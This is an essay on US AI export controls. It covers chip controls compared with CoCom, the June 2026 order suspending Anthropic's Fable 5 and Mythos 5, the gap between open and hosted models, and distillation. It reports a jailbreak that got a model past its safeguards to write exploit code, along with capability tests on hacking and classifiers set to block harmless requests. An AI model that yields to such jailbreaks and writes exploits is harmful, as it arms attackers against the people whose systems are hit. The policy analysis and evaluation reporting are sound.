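The long-run cost depends on whether Chinese customers come back. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. American satellite makers' share of the world market similarly fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, after foreign firms began designing products without American parts to avoid the export rules. The decline included customers in friendly countries, as Finan had found for instruments in the 1980s. Chipmakers have less room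 to avoid American technology for now, since few suppliers outside the United States can replace Nvidia's chips or American design software.

### Lind and Mastanduno's comparison with CoCom

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno apply three lessons from CoCom to China: control lists grow, goods leak, and allies quarrel.

President Biden's officials promised a "small yard" of controlled technologies with a "high fence" around it, but the yard grew. Chinese law and policy tie private companies closely to the armed forces, which makes almost any advanced product look military. Politicians compete to seem tough, and every crisis brings calls for more controls. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought "every day" to keep the yard small while the Pentagon and other agencies pushed to expand it. As the list of controlled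 technologies grows, officials must check more licences and allied firms stand to lose more sales.

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit this lesson only partly. The administration has added countries and data centres to the rules, but it has also licensed stronger chips and dropped most of a worldwide licensing system drawn up under Biden. The H20 was banned and then allowed again within months as part of a trade negotiation. In the 1980s, CoCom members similarly complained that Washington used controls as a bargaining tool. Firms could not plan around rules that changed with superpower relations.

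Lind and Mastanduno say the controls leaked through smugglers, shell companies, rented chips and stockpiling. The United States usually announced its controls before its allies did, so Chinese firms had time to buy lithography machines and chemicals from Japan and the Netherlands. CoCom's decisions had at least applied to all members at once.

They also think the allies have less reason to cooperate than they did during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of the CoCom countries' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers need. The Netherlands faces no direct threat from China, and a former American official said it had agreed to restrict exports of its machines only "under significant duress." The United States has let Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea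 and TSMC of Taiwan supply their own factories in China with some controlled equipment, which kept the allies cooperating but weakened the embargo.

### Better absorption and fewer suppliers

China is good at using the foreign technology it gets, and this is the biggest difference from the Cold War. Soviet factories often could not run Western equipment properly, whereas SMIC uses older lithography machines to make chips that many people thought would require the newest machines. Chinese firms have linked thousands of weaker chips to train their models. One expert estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 weakened for export, to match 1,000 H100s. Chinese companies also lead the world in solar panels and batteries, industries in which they began by learning from foreigners.

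Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls will work less well against China than they did against the Soviet Union, and might even speed up Chinese innovation. That is plausible over a decade or more. In the short run, however, controls should be more effective against China, because it would make better use of the Western machines it is denied. The Soviet Union would have been far behind anyway, so the controls added perhaps one or two years to its lag in chips. SMIC would probably be much closer to TSMC than it is now if it had ASML's best machines.

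The strongest argument for the controls is the small number of suppliers. Soviet buyers who could not get a milling machine in one country could try another, but a Chinese company that cannot buy ASML's newest machine has no other supplier and would need many years to build its own. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions until after 2030. The Institute for Progress uses this point to dispute the argument that selling Nvidia chips to China would weaken Huawei. It says the equipment controls prevent Huawei from making chips at scale regardless of demand, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for Chinese firms anyway. Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s fits that prediction.

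Epoch AI also estimated how well the memory controls would hold up against smuggling. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as all its Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The estimate assumes that SMIC and Huawei stay roughly on their published schedules, and Chinese firms have beaten Western expectations before. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and no longer considered SMIC the bottleneck.

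The controls have probably delayed Chinese chipmaking more than CoCom delayed Soviet chipmaking, at least until China can build its own lithography machines. Their effect on Chinese AI models looks much smaller. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American hosted ones in early December 2026, even though Huawei's best chip was about four years behind Nvidia's.

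## 2025–2026: restrictions on access to hosted models

Chip controls limit what a Chinese company can train, but they don't limit its use of models trained by American companies. The developers of those models decide who gets an account, and before 2026 the American government had never applied an export control to a particular model. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Americans lost access as well.

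### What a company or a government can restrict

A customs officer has nothing to inspect when a company sells access to a hosted model, but there are still several things to restrict:

| Restriction on | Who has decided it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mostly the company | Developers keep them private; a 2025 rule would have added export licences |
| Use from certain countries | The company | Anthropic bars use from within China |
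| Use by foreign nationals | The state | The order of June 2026 |
| Particular abilities | The company, under some official pressure | Fable 5 blocks many requests about hacking |
| The release date | The company, increasingly with the government | OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 |

Anthropic bans use of its models from within China (Fortune, 2026). The ban is the company's own policy, and export law did not clearly require it. The Commerce Department had advised firms in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

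A company can roughly enforce a country ban by checking internet addresses and payment details, though users can disguise both. Nationality is harder to check, because a French engineer in Boston may have the same kind of internet address and payment details as her American colleague. The export rules count as foreign anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a proper check would mean asking every user for proof of citizenship or residency. Many people also use a model through their employer's software, and the developer may never deal with them directly.

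### The rule on weights that never took effect

The government first tried to control model weights. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced license requirements for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets the starting threshold at 10^26 computational operations in training. Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology.

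The exceptions were wide. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could send weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. The last exception would have raised the limit automatically as open models improved, unlike the old limits on computer speed.

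On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule. It formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

The licence requirement would probably have changed little. Developers of hosted models already had commercial reasons to keep their weights private, and American firms would not have needed a licence to store them in most places they might want to. The requirement would not have prevented theft either. The rule's security conditions for storing weights abroad might have mattered more.

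### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview without a government order, because it judged the model a large advance in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that is right, Anthropic was withholding a real advantage, though a narrower one than its announcement suggested.

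On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reports that the public got Fable 5, with extra restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and trusted partners got Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous.

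Fable 5 could be weak at hacking and still be Anthropic's best public model at everything else. CoCom officials could not weaken a dual-use computer for only its dangerous uses. The closest hardware equivalent is a weakened chip such as the H20, which is worse for every customer.

Mythos Preview did not count towards the open-closed gap while it was available only to partners, so the measured gap understated how far the best American models were ahead of the open ones.

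### The order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon jailbroke Fable 5, using carefully chosen prompts to get past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 11, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern about the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

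Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

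The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

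On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, probably because officials could vet the short list of known organisations that used it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On June 30 the department withdrew the whole order, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

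Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. He warned in the letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" (Noqta, 2026). Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work with them, and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

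### Was the danger real?

Officials said the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous abilities. According to Fortune, David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Politico quoted a senior official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some also reportedly suspected that someone in China had gained access to Mythos. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

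Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, developers could hardly release new models. It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration.

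Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result, but other laboratories could repeat them. If the result was right, a ban on Fable 5 could not have kept this particular ability from anyone. CoCom had the same problem with personal computers that Soviet buyers could get from Taiwan.

The officials had a better argument about what the next jailbreak might unlock. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of them. Those abilities were not freely available elsewhere. But this argument was nearly as strong on June 30 as on June 12, since the new classifier targeted one technique. Anthropic's changed relations with the government, including its promises about future models, probably explain the reversal better than any change in the risk.

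The order also clashed with policy on chips. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government had been willing to loosen its chip controls.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. He cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to impose a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreigner.

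If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's own country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to a hosted model counts as an export, because the user gets answers without seeing the weights.

The essay compares a model's answers with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, an answer from Fable 5 would not become an export just because a rival could train its own model on such answers, a practice known as distillation.

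Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible. He has suggested that a model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled product. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not say which controlled products they could help anyone make. The essay's reading seems stronger on that point.

Congress had also been acting as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill was aimed mainly at rented chips, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it could also affect how BIS treats AI models.

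Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

### What the order cost

There is little direct evidence of lost sales. The order lasted 18 days, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so many probably kept paying. Some firms had built Fable 5 into their products, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to look for hidden connections to it in sales systems and coding tools. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt the people who use such models to defend computer systems. Partners using Mythos 5 for that purpose lost access for two weeks.

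The evidence that users turned elsewhere comes mainly from Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They list three releases as responses to the order:

- The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could download it and run it without regard to borders.
- Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day after that, built on Alibaba's Qwen.
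- The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of "the risk of export controls".

No one could have trained a new model from scratch in response to the order by the next morning. The order gave these developers a selling point, and perhaps a reason to release that week, but the releases don't show that any customer switched to their models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, since the order was less than three weeks old when they wrote. Comparing the same customers' usage in May and August would give better evidence, but they offer no such comparison.

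The longer-term cost is more plausible but unquantified. In the 1980s, European companies worried more about losing an American supplier than about slow licences. Now a customer has seen a model disappear within hours because of a letter addressed to someone else. According to Fortune, the risk of another shutdown could also hurt Anthropic's planned public share offering.

### Official steps since June

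A June 2 executive order had already set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners for early access. On the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

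In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter was not "based on a phone call" and had followed from an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and he said they did not have to. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary system. That threat makes the system less voluntary than the order describes.

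The Remote Access Security Act was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The November rule on foreign data centres requires a licence to export the chip, so BIS did not have to call remote use an export, which had been the problem with the June order. The same rule deleted the category for model weights. That left the government with no general export rule written for advanced AI models at the start of December, though it could still impose controls by letter.

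Among allies, the European Union has gone furthest with binding rules on the models themselves. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce rules requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. These rules concern safety in Europe and do not keep foreigners from using a model. Europeans reacted angrily to the June order, but a second IAPP article argues that it was probably not aimed at Europe and that officials had used the only legal tool immediately available. That is consistent with the government first asking Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone.

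### Compared with CoCom goods

| | CoCom goods | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| After the sale | The seller could not take them back | The developer can end access within hours |
| Diversion | Middlemen resold machines | There is no machine to resell, but a customer can pass on answers or share an account |
| What the buyer learns | Little from most finished products, much from training | Answers that can help train another model |
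| Who decides | All members had to approve an exception | One company, or one government |
| Who pays | Mostly firms trading with friendly countries | In June 2026, every customer |

Developers can cut off access to a hosted model, which is an advantage over the older controls. The VAX computers that reached the Soviet Union in 1983 could be used to design chips for years, while Fable 5 stopped working less than five hours after the letter arrived. Monitoring also gives a developer a better chance of noticing a middleman than an exporter had after shipping a machine he never saw again. But users who are cut off keep the answers and code they have already saved.

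A hosted model's answers don't fit the Bucy report's distinction between products and know-how. A single answer is a product and reveals almost nothing about how the model works, but a very large collection of answers can teach another model some of the same skills. A developer can limit that risk by watching for suspicious customers, but can't remove it while selling answers.

The June order, like the controls of the 1980s, mainly burdened friendly customers. Anthropic had already barred use from within China, so nearly everyone who lost access to Fable 5 was American or in a country Anthropic served. Chinese rivals lost at most 18 days of access to a model they were already barred from using, so the order probably caused them almost no delay.

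The order also barred laboratory staff on temporary visas from using their employers' models, and their work may be harder to replace than a customer's subscription. Graylin and Rosenwasser say it barred most of the laboratories' engineers, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because the order did not cover those who had become citizens or lawful residents.

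The exemption for trusted partners resembles the bulk licences of the 1980s, which favoured large firms. If developers build reliable identity checks, a future order could apply only to foreigners. Allied customers would then bear most of the losses, and they also have the most reason to try an open-weight model.

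## 2026: how large the open-closed gap is and how open developers close it

Blocking foreigners from a hosted model achieves little if they can download one nearly as good a few months later. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public hosted model in general ability. In hacking, the ability that prompted the June order, most estimates of the gap in 2026 were between four and seven months.

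### What the tests found

Raschka measured the general gap on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is awkward for comparing models across years because its tests change from version to version. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, while the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo had 337 and 323. Those scores put Kimi about three months behind and Ergo about six.

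The size of the gap in days depends on which release date is counted. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on November 4. Raschka's release-day figure of 64 days runs to the later date. Customers willing to use Moonshot's servers waited 52 days.

The gap in hacking is longer. In mid-October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between March's GPT-5.4 (157) and April's GPT-5.5 (162), while the best hosted models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so about two months of the lag had built up since then.

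Government testers got similar figures by other means. In July AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, such as taking a program apart to find its flaws, and had them carry out multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gave the network result less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

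The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model four months behind in hacking, but six months behind in general ability.

Two weeks later the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It was weaker at writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

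Kimi K3.1 Pro then made up much of that difference. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the open model reached its level about five months later. AISI judged that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

These figures can overstate what the public can get from the American models. CAISI switched off their outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions run with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2, an open model, refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. For an attacker who cannot get past a hosted model's safeguards, the practical gap is therefore shorter than the measured one, and on some tasks the open model may already be the better tool.

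### Why the numbers differ

GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, is a good model for comparing methods because many people tested it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open models on the Intelligence Index, gives it the shortest lag.

| Test | Hosted model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
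| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

One reason for the spread is that many tests have become too easy. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
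| Programming, public test | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Programming, unpublished test | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Writing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so a model could be a year behind and still look level. An index that averages in many such tests will make the gap look shorter than it is. CAISI tries to avoid this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. Questions that every model answers correctly then have almost no effect on the measured gap. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91 percent with 400 more points.

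Familiar tests also overstate models' abilities. The public programming test consists of real problems from well-known software projects, and developers can train on similar material, or on the answers themselves if these have spread over the internet. CAISI wrote the unpublished test itself, so no model could have seen it. In that test, a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the unpublished one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on CAISI's test it was well below the older Opus 4.6. Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI used one from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

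*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Training to the test probably explains most of the difference, but private tests may also favour different skills. The choice of skill alone can change the measured lag by months. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs.

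The order of the models can even depend on which index is used. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. On the Progress Index, from the same firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro tied with Fable 5.1.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All these figures compare open models with hosted ones that outsiders can use or test, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one laboratory's best model improves by 10 points a month and the best open model by 8, and that from January the laboratory keeps its best models to itself and sells only a weaker version. The laboratory's best model would gain 2 points a month on the best open model, but outsiders could compare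 the open model only with the weaker version.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's best model | 100 | 160 |
| Laboratory's best public model | 100 | 120 |
| Best open-weight model | 60 | 108 |
| Public gap, at 10 points a month | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| True gap, at 10 points a month | 4 months | 5.2 months |

Anyone comparing public models would conclude that the open developers had nearly caught up, when in fact they had lost more than a month.

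Anthropic's Mythos Preview had this effect for about two months in 2026. It scored 57.2 percent in CAISI's exploit-writing test, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5, the best public model in that comparison. GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 and 36 behind Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Outsiders seldom get to test the laboratories' private models, so they don't know how much stronger those models usually are. Any estimate of the open-closed gap is therefore a minimum for the laboratories' real lead.

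### How the gap has moved since 2023

SemiAnalysis describes Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, as the first open model that approached the frontier. Later flagship releases show no steady trend. These are their lags on the day the weights came out, with everything before 2026 now of historical interest only:

| Weights released | Model | Lag | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 months | Progress |
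| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 months | Intelligence |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months | Progress |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.1 months | Progress |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | Progress |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 5.8 months | Progress |

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart. The two indexes are not quite comparable, but the gap fell from almost ten months to just over four, which is too much for differences in method to explain alone. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and that one change brought as much improvement as months of ordinary progress.

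The average gap has changed less. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open models had trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points, on its general index. For the first five months of 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points. The gap in hacking narrowed instead. AISI measured it at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months in July 2026. On the 17 benchmarks above, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. Because the results are mixed, the safest reading is that the general gap has stayed at roughly two to six months since 2024, apart from brief exceptions such as DeepSeek V3.

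### Research and computing power

The obvious explanation for how open developers keep up is their own work. They have fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals, and their largest recent gains have come from post-training. Developers first train a base model on an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, they give the base model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it towards those that scored well, a method called reinforcement learning.

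noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Moonshot did much the same. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that model builds on the base of Kimi K3, and Moonshot put much more computing power into reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Between the two releases, about 100 days apart, Moonshot's lag on the Progress Index fell from 95 days to 64. So the company covered about 131 days of the hosted models' progress in 100 days and saved a month.

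That month is the best available estimate of what a single round of post-training can do. It may reflect more than Moonshot's own research, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers would do so during post-training.

Funding limits this route. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is very small by American standards, though it had doubled every year since 2022. Investors have been generous, and the company's market value rose about tenfold to $65 billion in the six months after it went public in January 2026. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run gap as more a matter of economics than of ability. On that view, open developers can keep pace as long as somebody pays for ever larger training runs, but nobody knows how long anyone will do so when the product is free to download.

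### Published methods and moving staff

Open developers also learn from one another's papers, though this does not help with methods that closed developers keep secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, without publishing the training method. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with R1, and released the weights and a description of how it had trained them, so others could skip the experiments that DeepSeek had needed. Moonshot built its 2025 model Kimi K2 on largely the same architecture as DeepSeek V3.

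Nobody has estimated how many months this saves. It must save some time, since 130 days is little time to reinvent a method knowing only that it works, and the next developer also had the recipe. But the leading American laboratories publish little about their newest methods, so published papers mostly help open developers keep up with each other. Hosted developers can read the same papers, and what they learn does not narrow the gap.

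Staff who change employers take unpublished methods with them. The Bucy report of 1976 ranked this kind of teaching far above the sale of finished products as a way to transfer technology. Tencent, which also releases open-weight models, made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. One senior hire could plausibly save a team months of failed experiments, since much of what a researcher learns is what not to try, but no one has measured how much any such move shortened a lag.

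### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher, and the model that trains on its outputs is the student. Language models write a word at a time (strictly, pieces of words), and for each next word the model computes a probability for every word it knows. A developer who owns both models can train the student to reproduce all of those probabilities, by making this quantity as small as possible:

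> loss = − Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A user of a hosted model usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so the student trains on that word as if the teacher had given it a probability of one. Each example contains much less information than the teacher's full probabilities, p, but the teacher picks its words according to p, so the average over very many examples leads to the same result. That is why the number of answers matters so much. A worked solution also teaches the student more than a bare result because it trains the student on every step, so developers of hosted models often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

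A teacher model can also grade the student model's own attempts, which provides the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Companies use all these methods legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is over taking a competitor's outputs in violation of its terms of use.

### How much a student gains

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 contains one of the clearest published comparisons between training a model on another model's outputs and training it by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used a base model of 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model solved about 73 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest after training on 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce, but 47 percent after reinforcement learning without a teacher model. Soon afterwards, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen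 model of the same size on only 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same contest rose from 27 to 50 percent, or from 8 problems to 15.

An earlier experiment had come out differently. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on examples of ChatGPT's output. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models improved little or not at all on tests outside the range of those examples. They had learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge. The results are compatible if distillation mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has in some form. By 2025 the base models were much better, and the examples taught them how to work through problems instead of how to phrase answers.

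Unfortunately, none of these results can be used to estimate how many months distillation takes off the gap at the frontier. All the students were small and far weaker than their teachers, so they had a lot of room to improve. Moonshot's models have trillions of parameters and are already close to the best hosted ones, and nobody has published a comparison of such a model trained with and without a foreign teacher.

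### The complaints of 2026 and the White House memorandum

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic does not sell to China, so the companies had to hide their identities, partly by spreading their requests over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its requests to that model within a day. The same month, Google reported a smaller effort to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models using more than 100,000 prompts. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a U.S. House committee.

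The official response came on April 23, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He described industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to distil American models. The government promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate their defences, develop good practice with them, and consider ways to hold the foreign companies to account. The memorandum created no new offence or licence requirement. Kratsios also conceded that distilled models do not fully match the originals, though they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. If so, distillation may explain some of the difference between results on public and private benchmarks.

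Sceptics have several good arguments. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and only the accusers can see the records behind their counts. Some of the counts are also small. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its small students from R1, so they can hardly explain a large model's abilities. The counts also don't match the ranking of the companies. MiniMax had by far the most exchanges, but its models were not the leading open ones of 2026. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, was not among the three companies that Anthropic named in February. Anthropic may have missed a campaign by Z.ai, though, and other campaigns by the companies it did name.

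The hacking results offer independent evidence about distillation, because hosted models refuse many hacking requests and so provide fewer answers to train on. In July it was reasonable to think, as The Decoder suggested, that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 scored only 32 percent at writing exploits, against an average of 76 percent for the leading American models. Since then Kimi K3.1 Pro has reached the level of Mythos 5 in attacks on networks, although Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. Such fast progress in an area where hosted models often refuse to help suggests that it came from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning. The timing supports this too, because Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Moonshot's servers 52 days after Fable 5.1, which left little time to collect that model's answers, train on them and test the result. Older hosted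 models could still have supplied useful examples.

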